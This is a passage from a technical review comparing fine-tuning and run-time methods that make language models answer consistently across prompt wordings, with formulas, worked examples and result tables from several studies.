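| One from ZOPO, an optimiser that aims for accuracy | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
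| 400 in rotation (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

The PAFT row uses the default settings. The paper's main comparison gives slightly different figures because it combines results from different schedules for different test sets, but the conclusion is the same. PAFT was about four points more accurate than the best single-prompt method, and its accuracy varied much less between prompts.

Wei and colleagues found that the model without fine-tuning varied most, and that fine-tuning on one human-written prompt reduced the standard deviation by about 40 percent. These findings don't quite support their argument for the method, which is that fine-tuning often makes a model less robust to wording. The findings do show that fine-tuning on a single prompt misses much of the possible improvement.

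The held-out prompts were a random sample from the same ten models that wrote the training prompts, so the test is easier than one with prompts from a new source. PAFT also varies only the prompt around each question, so to prepare the chatbot for tenants' unusual phrasing, the letting agency's developer would have to rotate rewordings of the emails as well.

Most of the method's benefit came from about ten good prompts, and adding more brought only small gains. The fine-tuned model finished its test runs in about an hour on average, while the models trained on one prompt took more than four hours. The researchers attribute the difference to shorter answers. The version of *PAFT* that Wei, Ou and colleagues (2025) presented at a conference that November extends the tests to reinforcement learning, mathematics and tool use. It reports 7 percent higher accuracy on unseen prompts than standard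 methods.

Developers were varying templates before PAFT. The FLAN collection, which Google researchers released for instruction tuning, has ten hand-written templates for each of 62 public datasets. Companies seldom publish the training data for their commercial models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it varies the wording this way.

Training on varied templates doesn't completely remove a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on FLAN examples that each appeared in two templates. The model then averaged 69.2 percent on new instructions for familiar tasks, but 63.1 percent when a program replaced some of the words in those instructions with similar ones. With the ordinary loss, the model learns from each copy of an example separately, so a consistency objective is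 added to link the copies.

### Penalising different answers to two wordings

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, studied requests to voice assistants. For each request, a model has to name the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, and label details such as the time. One of their fine-tuned models correctly classified "create an alarm for today at ten am" as an alarm request, but classified the paraphrase "set a reminder for today at ten am" as a calendar request.

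Their method, PPCL, trains on the original and altered wordings side by side. In simplified notation, its loss is

*L* = *λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*C*′ + *λ*₃*D*.

*C* is the cross-entropy loss on the original wording and *C*′ is the same loss on the altered wording, with the same correct label. *D* is the consistency objective. It measures how far apart the model's two output distributions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the distributions are *p* and *q*, and *m* is their average, then

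*D* = ½ [Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)],

which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. PPCL calculates *D* for each output token and takes the average. Paraphrases can change the length of the output, so for these it first averages the distributions within each response and then compares the two averages. The weights *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ set the balance between the three terms, and the researchers tuned them for each dataset.

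Suppose that "alarm" and "calendar" are the only possible answers, that "alarm" is correct for both wordings and that all three weights are 1. Before training, the model gives "alarm" a probability of 0.9 for the original wording and 0.3 for the paraphrase. The average distribution is then 0.6 for "alarm" and 0.4 for "calendar", so

*D* = ½ [0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4)] ≈ 0.205.

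The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training. All the probabilities are invented.

| State of the model | P(alarm), original | P(alarm), paraphrase | *C* | *C*′ | *D* | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.205 | 1.514 |
| The paraphrase improves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.010 | 0.338 |
| The original gets worse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0 | 2.408 |

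The last row is the best by *D* alone because the model gives exactly the same wrong answer to both wordings, but it is the worst of the three once the two labelled terms are included.

The experiments similarly show that different forms of training help with different changes in wording. Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on MASSIVE, a public set of assistant requests. They then measured how much its accuracy fell when they paraphrased requests or replaced words with synonyms or with similar-sounding words, which imitate speech recognition errors. The table gives the share of lost intent accuracy that each form of training recovered.

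| Terms in the loss | Altered examples added | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* + *D* | 3,000 to 6,000 | 5% | 13% | 9% |
| *C* + *C*′ | 3,000 to 6,000 | 46% | 60% | 31% |
| *C* + *C*′ + *D* (PPCL) | 3,000 to 6,000 | 47% | 73% | 57% |
| *C* + *C*′ | about 50,000 | 45% | 71% | 57% |

The consistency objective did little without correct labels for the altered wordings. With those labels, it made almost no difference for sound-alikes but nearly doubled the recovery for paraphrases, matching what the researchers got from roughly ten times as many altered examples. It therefore seems most useful when good rewordings are scarce. PPCL recovered 69 percent of the loss in labelling details, averaged over the three kinds of change. For paraphrases, however, it recovered 60 percent, while the larger dataset recovered 74 percent.

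These percentages are relative losses, so they don't show the model's absolute accuracy. The same tools also produced both the training and test alterations, so the results provide little evidence about wordings from other sources.

In the alarm example, someone who asks for a reminder at ten may well want a calendar entry, not an alarm. The researchers filtered out altered wordings that an automatic measure scored as too different from the original, but this pair passed. After PPCL training, the model classified the reminder as an alarm, which the paper counts as a success. Wrong pairs distort scores when they are in a test set, and training on them can teach a model to ignore distinctions that users care about.

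### Comparing the model's internal states

A consistency objective can also compare the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Yan and colleagues' method, CoIN, trains the model to make these states similar when two prompts ask for the same thing and different when they don't.

CoIN pairs each training example with a positive and some negatives. The positive has the same question and answer in another template, while the negatives keep the template but change the question and answer. If the training example asks for the cost of six months at 1,200 euros, the positive could ask for it in other words, and a negative could use the original template to ask about eight months at 900 euros. Yan and colleagues chose negatives that resemble the training example because models already separate unrelated tasks well and would learn little from comparing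 them.

Let *s*⁺ be the similarity between the example's internal state and that of its positive match, and let *s*ⱼ be its similarity to the *j*th negative. CoIN measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The contrastive loss is

−log [exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*))],

where *τ* is set to 0.05 and controls how strongly small differences count. Suppose *s*⁺ is 0.9 and there is one negative. If the negative's similarity is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if that similarity is 0.8 and to 0.02 if it is 0.7. A model that treated all prompts alike would therefore get a high loss, which makes this objective harder to satisfy in a useless way than *D* is.

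CoIN adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The contrastive loss becomes very small late in training, so CoIN scales it up to a size similar to that of the cross-entropy loss. The paper describes 1,000 as the maximum scaling factor, although its printed formula would make 1,000 the minimum. Much larger factors reduced the model's accuracy.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isolates the effect of the contrastive loss, because the two models were trained on the same data and differed in nothing else. Yan and colleagues tested both on ten language datasets, with six new instructions for each kind of change.

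| Change to the instruction | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Misspelled words | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Words replaced by similar ones | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrased | 67.9% | 69.4% |

The paper gives the average gain as 2.5 points, though the rows above average about 2.9. The training data contained only correct rewordings, yet the gain was smallest for paraphrases and larger for misspellings and replaced words. This is some evidence that practice with error-free variants can also help a model cope with errors. But the errors here were in the instructions, whereas a tenant's errors would be in the message itself. (A later section covers training on misspelled text.)

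The tasks in this test also appeared in the training data, so only the instructions were new. The next section covers how well the gains from PPCL and CoIN carry over to other settings.

### Training against shifts that stand in for paraphrases

PPCL and CoIN both need a person or a model to write the other wordings. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) avoids this by changing the model's internal state directly. Fu and Barez first gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B a hundred requests, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases. The paraphrase that produced the worst answer tended to put the model in a state further than usual from the one the original wording produced. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was 0.36, so distance is a weak sign of a bad wording.

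Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, treats a large shift in the internal state as a stand-in for a difficult paraphrase. Each training step of this kind has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, the program looks for the largest shift *δ* that hardly changes the model's loss on a good response. Formally, it maximises ‖*δ*‖ subject to |*J*(*δ*) − *J*(0)| ≤ *ε*, where *J*(*δ*) is the loss with the shift added and *ε* is a small allowance. A penalty grows whenever the change in loss exceeds that allowance.
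2. With the shift fixed, the program updates the weights to reduce *J*(*δ*).

The training also includes ordinary fine-tuning steps, without which the results were much worse.

The limit on *J* is meant to preserve the meaning of the request, on the grounds that a faithful paraphrase shouldn't make a good response much less likely. This is only a rough test, because a shifted internal state may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The limit also keeps the shifted version from being much harder for the model than the original. The method therefore searches for distant wordings, which are expected to resemble bad ones because of the correlation of 0.36.

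Fu and Barez tested the method on RobustAlpaca, the set of a hundred requests and their paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini judged how likely each answer was to be preferred to GPT-4's answer to the original request. The worst-case win rate uses the least successful wording of each request.

| Model | Worst case, ordinary fine-tuning | Worst case, with the method | Average, ordinary fine-tuning | Average, with the method |
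|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.44% | 1.99% | 15.39% | 15.48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 1.59% | 12.62% | 14.05% |
| Llama 2 13B (40 requests only) | 0.04% | 4.01% | 13.24% | 14.08% |

The reported worst-case improvement of 0.5 to 4 points is accurate, but the starting scores were close to zero. Even after training, a user with the least favourable wording would nearly always get an answer worse than GPT-4's. The size of the gain is also uncertain. On Llama 3 8B, the method's worst-case score was 1.99 percent in the main comparison but 4.98 percent in a separate experiment on which parts of the method matter. That difference is several times the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

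After the researchers added preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, Llama 3 8B had an average win rate of 31.5 percent with their method and 24.6 percent without it. For the worst-performing wordings, the win rates were only 5.1 and 4.8 percent, so the method did little for users who happened to choose those wordings.

In the same paper, two other training methods lowered Llama 3 8B's average win rate. An older consistency objective lowered it from 15.39 to 11.64 percent, though it raised the worst-case win rate further, to 3.09 percent. Adding 10,000 paraphrased requests to the ordinary training data lowered the average to 13.75 percent. But in PAFT's tests, varied prompts greatly improved accuracy. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ, but training on varied data clearly doesn't guarantee better answers.

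### Writing the comparison out

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trains the model to compare wordings explicitly. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question and a paraphrase of it. The instructions are to restate the question, write a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and check that the same option is still correct. If the model writes out these steps in use, each answer takes longer and costs more.

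Choi had two commercial models paraphrase questions from existing exams, so that each question had three wordings. Llama-3.1-8B then answered every wording with the answer options in eight orders. Choi kept a question if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings.

Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of an average standard deviation. The table gives the score converted back to that average, so lower numbers mean accuracy varied less across the three wordings of a question.

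| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22 points | 16 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 16 points | 14 points |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15 points | 16 points |
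| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 14 points | 13 points |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4 points | 3 points |

Llama seems to benefit most, but this is partly because Choi selected questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on those questions, just as the lowest scorers in a class tend to do better on a retest. The results for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem, and their gains in consistency are small.

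In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate. Before training, Mistral's accuracy varied less than Llama's, but Mistral got only about a third of the answers right.

### When the wordings agree on a wrong answer

Every method so far uses correct or highly rated responses, which cost money to collect. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, do without them by treating the model's own majority answer as the training label. For each question, the method works as follows:

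1. The model answers the question in every available template, of which there were between 4 and 15 per dataset.
2. If more than half the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the program skips the question.
3. The program raises the probability of the majority answer in every template.
4. It finds the templates in which the model chose that answer most confidently and pulls the output distributions for the remaining templates towards the average of this group. It also pulls the members of the group towards one another. If all the templates already agree with high confidence, only this last pull applies.

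In simplified notation, the full loss for one question with *V* templates is

*L* = (*λ*/*V*) Σᵥ [−log P(*y*\* | *x*ᵥ)] + *β* JS(*T*) + (*w*/|*S*|) Σₛ KL(*q*ₛ ‖ *q̄*).

Here *y*\* is the majority answer, *x*ᵥ is the question in template *v*, *T* is the confident group and *S* contains the other templates. JS is the same kind of divergence as *D* in PPCL, extended to more than two distributions. KL, a related divergence, measures how far each remaining distribution *q*ₛ is from the confident group's average, *q̄*. The weight *w* increases with the confidence gap between the two groups.

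Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 classification datasets. With Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two randomly chosen templates led to the same answer rose by 11.62 points, from about 67 to 78 percent. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels, rose by 8.94 points. Training on the majority answer alone, without step 4, raised agreement by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36. Step 4, the more complicated part of the method, therefore added about half a point of F1 and did not increase agreement.

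The researchers also trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on others from the same public collection. Agreement and F1 generally improved on the held-out templates too.

The method is risky because the majority answer can be wrong. Suppose the letting agency's chatbot gets the same question in ten wordings and answers 7,000 euros to eight of them and the correct 7,200 to the other two. The method would train the model to answer 7,000 to all ten. Tenants who used those two wordings would now get the wrong answer as well, while the agreement score would rise to 100 percent.

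In the experiments, greater agreement between templates did not always come with more correct answers. Training Llama-3.2-3B on WinoGrande, a test of which of two things a sentence refers to, raised agreement from 80.9 to 98.9 percent. F1 rose only from 52.2 to 66.8, so the model gave nearly the same answers in every template, but many of them were still wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose by more than five points while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

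Skipping questions without a majority removes only a few doubtful labels. In Qwen's validation data, 93.9 percent of questions had a majority answer, and those answers had an F1 of only 59.5. The method still improved F1 on most datasets, probably because the majority answer is right more often than the answer from a single template. It helped least where the original model was weakest and its majority answers were least reliable.

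The methods differ in what they vary and in what steers them towards the right answer.

| Method | What varies in training | What steers it towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| PAFT | Application prompt | The correct answer with every prompt |
| PPCL | User input | The correct label for both wordings |
| CoIN | Template | The correct answer, and contrast with different questions in the same template |
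| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | Internal state, standing in for the user input | A highly rated response |
| RoParQ's fine-tuning | User input | The correct option |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | Template | The model's own majority answer |

Correct labels are the strongest safeguard, but they don't guarantee accuracy on new questions, as Llama's drop in maths accuracy shows. They also protect only against wrong answers, not against wrong pairings such as the alarm and the reminder.

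A developer with few labels can check how often the majority answer is right before relying on it. The letting agency, for example, could run its two hundred answered emails through the chatbot in several wordings and compare the majority answers with the correct ones. Training on the majority answers to thousands of unlabelled emails might be worth the risk if 95 percent of them are right in this test, but if only 60 percent are, the developer should spend the money on labels instead.

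The developer also has to decide which messages to group together. A misspelled question can usually go with its correct version, but a question that leaves out the length of stay needs its own group of rewordings that omit the same fact. The label for that group should be a question asking how long the tenant will stay. If the training data paired the incomplete question with the complete one, any of these methods would push the model to quote 7,200 euros to a tenant who had never mentioned six months.

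## How the training methods compare, and why their gains transfer poorly

PAFT, PPCL and CoIN each use their own models, datasets and wordings, and test mostly on tasks that the model practised in training. Their scores therefore don't show which method is best or how well any of them works on a new task. The letting agency needs to know both, because it has to choose a method and its tenants will ask about deposits even if it trains its chatbot on rewordings of rent questions.

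### The same test for every method

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with each method on 48 datasets, including question answering, summaries and sentiment. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B (the last number is the parameter count in billions), all base models without instruction tuning. People had written the templates, and the researchers removed those that changed the task.

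Fine-tuning works in batches, which are groups of examples from which the program computes one change to the weights. The researchers composed the batches in four ways:

- one template per dataset throughout training, as in ordinary fine-tuning
- all templates, shuffled at random
- all templates, but only one in any batch, which resembles PAFT's schedule
- all wordings of an example together in the same batch.

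They also trained with PPCL, which penalises different outputs for equivalent prompts, and CoIN, which makes the model's internal states for such prompts more similar. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an answer's word sequence overlaps with a reference answer's. The table gives the worst-prompt scores, averaged over the 11 test datasets.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
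|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| One template per batch | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| All wordings in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Varied templates clearly helped the two small models. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because five passes through the single-template data raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-prompt score only to 0.242. On Llama3.1-8B, however, every method except CoIN lowered the worst-prompt score. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend one template per batch as the most reliable choice for the worst case. Putting all wordings in one batch gave both small models slightly higher worst-prompt scores, but it did less well with the best templates.

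Every method left a large gap between the best and worst templates, equal to 40 to 57 percent of the mean score. The gap was largest after training on a single template, averaging about 56 percent across the four models, compared with 42 percent when training used one template per batch (calculated from the individual scores). Some of the gap is due to chance, because three of the test datasets have only 56 to 104 questions and the researchers compared up to 15 templates on each.

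For Qwen3-8B, an already capable model, putting four solved examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as the best training method. The untrained model averaged 0.660 with the examples, compared with 0.634 after single-template training and 0.673 after training with the best method. However, the examples came from the test tasks, which gave this approach an advantage, and including them makes every request longer.

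### How much of the gain stays with the training tasks

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on nearly the same experiment, also gives scores for new questions from the training tasks. Shuffled templates raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-prompt score from 0.472 to 0.662 on those tasks and from 0.274 to 0.309 on new tasks. Qwen3-0.6B gained 16 points on the training tasks and 6 on new ones. The gains were much smaller on new tasks, but the training tasks also came with familiar templates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of new tasks from that of new templates.

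This helps to explain why PAFT looked so much better in its own tests, which used new prompts but the same tasks as in training. It is also a reason for the letting agency to train on the questions its chatbot will get, and to hold out a whole topic, such as deposits, as well as some wordings, for testing.

Training on more templates also raised worst-prompt scores on the new tasks. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.379 with one template per dataset, 0.392 with three, and 0.452 with all available templates (about six on average). When Sadrieh trained Llama3.2-1B on the template that had scored best for each dataset, the model averaged 0.449, less than the 0.494 it reached with templates picked at random. The best template was the same for both small models on only about 30 percent of datasets.

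The thesis recommends shuffled templates over one template per batch, but the joint paper found the opposite on Qwen3-0.6B. Shuffling had the higher worst-prompt score in the thesis (0.441 against 0.416) and the lower one in the paper (0.406 against 0.449). One difference is that the main runs in the thesis used only templates that share the same expected answer. But CoIN used such templates in both studies, and its worst-prompt score on Llama3.2-1B still differed (0.384 in the thesis, 0.302 in the paper). If nearly repeating an experiment can change a score by 0.08, smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

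### Two wordings that pull one weight in opposite directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the effect of batches by conflict between gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss. Suppose one weight stands at 0.500. To improve the answer to "What will I pay in total?", training would raise it by 0.030. To improve the answer to "How much does it cost altogether?", training would lower it by 0.020. If both wordings are in the same batch, the program averages the two changes:

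(0.030 − 0.020) / 2 = 0.005.

The weight moves to 0.505, which does little for the first wording and slightly harms the second.

The researchers measured such conflicts while training the two Llama models with all wordings in one batch. At least two templates pushed 57 percent of the trained weights in opposite directions in the 1B model, and 64 percent in the 8B model. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18 to 20 percent of their size. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, which are closest to the wording.

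The templates' gradients conflict less than these figures suggest. If each of five templates pushed every weight in a random direction, at least two would disagree on about 94 percent of weights (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. Different questions in the same template would produce conflicting gradients too, but neither the paper nor the thesis measures how often.

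Conflict alone also doesn't explain why separate batches should help. In the example, a batch with only the first wording would move the weight to 0.530, and a batch with only the second would then move it back to 0.510. Two mixed batches would also end at 0.510. The results can differ in real training because the program recomputes the gradient after each change and adjusts its step size, but the paper doesn't test whether this accounts for the scores.

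### Why the added objectives didn't carry over

PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than varied templates alone. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, but shuffled templates reached 0.668. Sadrieh and Štefánik looked for the reason by measuring the quantities the two objectives are meant to improve.

The table shows PPCL's target, the divergence between outputs, at the start of the answer. Lower numbers mean more consistent outputs.

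| Training | Llama3.2-1B, training tasks | Llama3.2-1B, new tasks | Llama3.1-8B, training tasks | Llama3.1-8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

On the training tasks, shuffled templates had already removed most of the divergence, so PPCL had little to improve. On new tasks, its advantage shrank for the larger model and disappeared for the smaller one. PPCL seems to have taught the models which answers go with the templates they practised on, without teaching them to disregard phrasing in general. A chatbot trained this way could learn that "in total" and "altogether" call for the same sum, and still treat two versions of a deposit question differently.

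CoIN's training compares internal states at the last token of the correct answer, which is available during training. At that token, the states for equivalent prompts were more similar to one another than to the states for other questions by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. But at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to begin its own answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best method using varied templates alone. This is probably because equivalent prompts share an answer and CoIN's contrasting examples have a different one, so the model can satisfy the training objective by representing the answer it has just been given.

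Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying CoIN's objective at the last token of the prompt. The difference in similarity there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on the two small models, but average scores fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, and answers to single questions became no more consistent. Across the other methods, better separation at that token had gone with higher scores, so it may be a by-product of good training that doesn't help when a developer trains for it directly.

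Better tuning of PPCL and CoIN might narrow the gap between them and the simpler methods. The researchers chose a learning rate for each model and loss, but tuned PPCL's consistency weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because both objectives improved their own targets during training, at least on the Llama models.

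### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh estimates how much of the variation in single answers a dataset average hides, by comparing two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst result on each question, averaged over questions. The share that comes from the interaction of wording and question is

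1 − (global gap / local gap).

In the earlier invented test of ten rent questions, the model scored 70 percent with both wordings, so the global gap was 0. The local gap was 0.4 because four questions were answered correctly with one wording and incorrectly with the other. The interaction share was therefore 100 percent. If all four had been answered correctly with wording A and incorrectly with wording B, both gaps would have been 0.4 and the share would have been 0.

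In the thesis, the share averaged 54 percent. It exceeded 70 percent on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, but was only 15 percent on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Some of the interaction may come from near-guessing, since a model that scores two answers almost equally can switch between them for trivial reasons. But removing the worst templates would still leave much of the variation.

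Sadrieh's remedy acts on the gradients. Each batch contains every wording of its examples, and the program computes a separate gradient for each template. The first method, Prompt-TIES, then merges them in three steps:

1. It keeps the largest 80 percent of the values in each gradient and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining values and takes the sign of the sum as the agreed direction.
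3. It averages only the values that point in the agreed direction and ignores the others.

In the example with two wordings, if both values survive the first step, they sum to 0.030 − 0.020 = 0.010, so the agreed direction is up. The program discards the second wording's value for this weight and raises the weight by 0.030, six times as much as the plain average would. The second wording can still determine the direction for other weights. Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops a random 20 percent of the values and divides the rest by 0.8 to preserve their expected total.

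The table gives results on the new tasks for the two small models, whose weights Sadrieh trained in full. The per-example variance covers only questions that the model answered acceptably in at least one wording, because including questions it always gets wrong would make a poor model look stable.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B, mean score | Llama3.2-1B, variance | Qwen3-0.6B, mean score | Qwen3-0.6B, variance |
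|---|---|---|---|---|
| All templates, shuffled | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.124 |
| All wordings in one batch | 0.504 | 0.119 | 0.547 | 0.111 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.056 |

Merging roughly halved the variance but slightly lowered accuracy. Because it acts directly on the conflict and changes little else, it is better evidence for the gradient explanation than the comparison of batches. It did not improve the worst-prompt score, which on Llama3.2-1B was 0.304 with Prompt-TIES and 0.369 with one template per batch.

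The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Among questions that the model answered perfectly in at least one wording, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 21 percent for Llama3.2-1B and 40 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with shuffled templates. When Sadrieh had the models rank the possible answers by probability and marked the top one right or wrong, the reductions were only 8 and 2 percent. Sadrieh correctly points out in the thesis that the ranking of the best methods doesn't depend on the threshold for an acceptable answer, but doesn't mention how much the benefit shrinks.

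Six questions about causes and effects, each written in seven templates, show how Prompt-TIES affects single answers. The model trained on shuffled templates got 20 of the 42 answers right, and the Prompt-TIES model got 29. The Prompt-TIES model answered four of the questions the same way in every template. Three of those answers were right, and the fourth, that a couple who got engaged then "took some time apart", was wrong. Sadrieh chose the questions on which the shuffled model had been least consistent, so almost any other model would probably have looked more consistent on them.

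Merging lost its advantage on the two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Sadrieh suggests that the templates' changes to LoRA's added weights don't line up one by one, so comparing their signs is less meaningful. Merging also takes more memory because it holds a gradient for every template at once.

### Correcting the answer without training

Developers who can't train a model can correct its answers at run time. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared three such corrections with LoRA training on eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the prompt format, in the same ways as Sclar and colleagues. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

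The most successful correction was batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. A prompt can make a model favour one answer whatever the input. The method estimates this bias from a batch of *M* unlabelled inputs and subtracts it:

corrected score of *y* = log P(*y* | *x*) − (1/*M*) Σᵢ log P(*y* | *x*ᵢ).

Suppose the letting agency sorts messages into "repair" and "rent". For one message, the log-probabilities are −0.6 for "repair" and −0.9 for "rent", so the model picks "repair". Over the whole batch, they average −0.4 and −1.3, which shows that this prompt favours "repair". Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of −0.2 and +0.4, so the answer changes to "rent".

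An older method estimated the bias by replacing the input with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues found that this can introduce another bias. When the task is to decide whether an answer follows from a question and both read "N/A", the model tends to say yes because the two match. Calibrating on real inputs avoids this problem and needs no extra runs of the model.

Calibration raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the gap between formats on six. But it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90 percent of the examples, calibration dropped from second to third place among the five approaches, behind the uncorrected baseline. If nine in ten of the agency's messages are about repairs, a high average for "repair" is mostly accurate, and subtracting it would send repair requests to the wrong desk. Calibration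 also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't correct a rent total.

The second correction runs the same input in several formats and combines the results. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models, found that the best template for one model often did badly on another, and proposed averaging the answer probabilities. In the later comparison, averaging over five formats significantly reduced the gap on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy. A single bad format can change the averaged answer. If four formats give "repair" a probability of 0.55 and the fifth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.44, so the answer becomes "rent". A majority vote would still choose "repair" by four to one.

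Seleznyov and colleagues tried such a vote on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were leading models at the time, using ten of the tasks.

| Model | Mean best-to-worst gap, one format | Mean gap, vote over five formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger models were much steadier, although scores on single tasks could still differ by 8 to 10 points between formats. Voting reduced the gap in 19 of the 20 model-task pairs without lowering average accuracy. It doesn't need access to probabilities, but it requires five runs per question.

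The third correction, sensitivity-aware decoding, replaces random words in the input and penalises answers whose probability then changes a lot. It ranked last of the five approaches.

LoRA training on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but reduced the gap on only one of the eight models and increased it on another. Adding PPCL's consistency objective made both accuracy and the gap worse. The accuracy gain also did not transfer. When the training examples came from a different collection of instructions, accuracy fell below that of the baseline with two solved examples.

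### Written answers and ranked options

Part of the gap that remained after every training method may come from the researchers' rigid scoring, a problem criticized earlier. If the reference answer is "Yes" and a model correctly writes "Yes, it does follow", the usual Rouge-L formula gives it only 0.4 out of 1.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also report results for ranked answers, where the wording of the model's answer can't affect the score. For Qwen3-8B trained with one template per batch, ranking reduces the gap between the best and worst templates from 46 percent of the mean score to 14 percent. The benefit of training on varied templates also nearly disappears. Averaged over the four models, the gap is about 26 percent with either a single template or one template per batch, and mean accuracy is 50.0 percent with a single template and 50.7 percent with one per batch (all calculated from the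 individual scores). On this measure, PPCL was the best method on Llama3.1-8B, for both the average and the worst template.

The researchers prefer text overlap because a model in use has to write its answer without a list of options. They also argue that the right option can stay slightly ahead in a ranking while the written answer changes. Seleznyov and colleagues found the same contrast between formats. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points when the model wrote answers that had to match the correct one exactly, and 1.5 points when it ranked the options.

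Clumsy phrasing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the trained models' answers that Sadrieh read were generally in the expected format. A judge model given the correct answer, like the one Hua and colleagues used, could show how much of the gap a reader would notice. It would also make longer replies easier to test. Nearly all the test tasks in these studies have answers of a few words, whereas a tenant may get a paragraph.

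### Choosing a method

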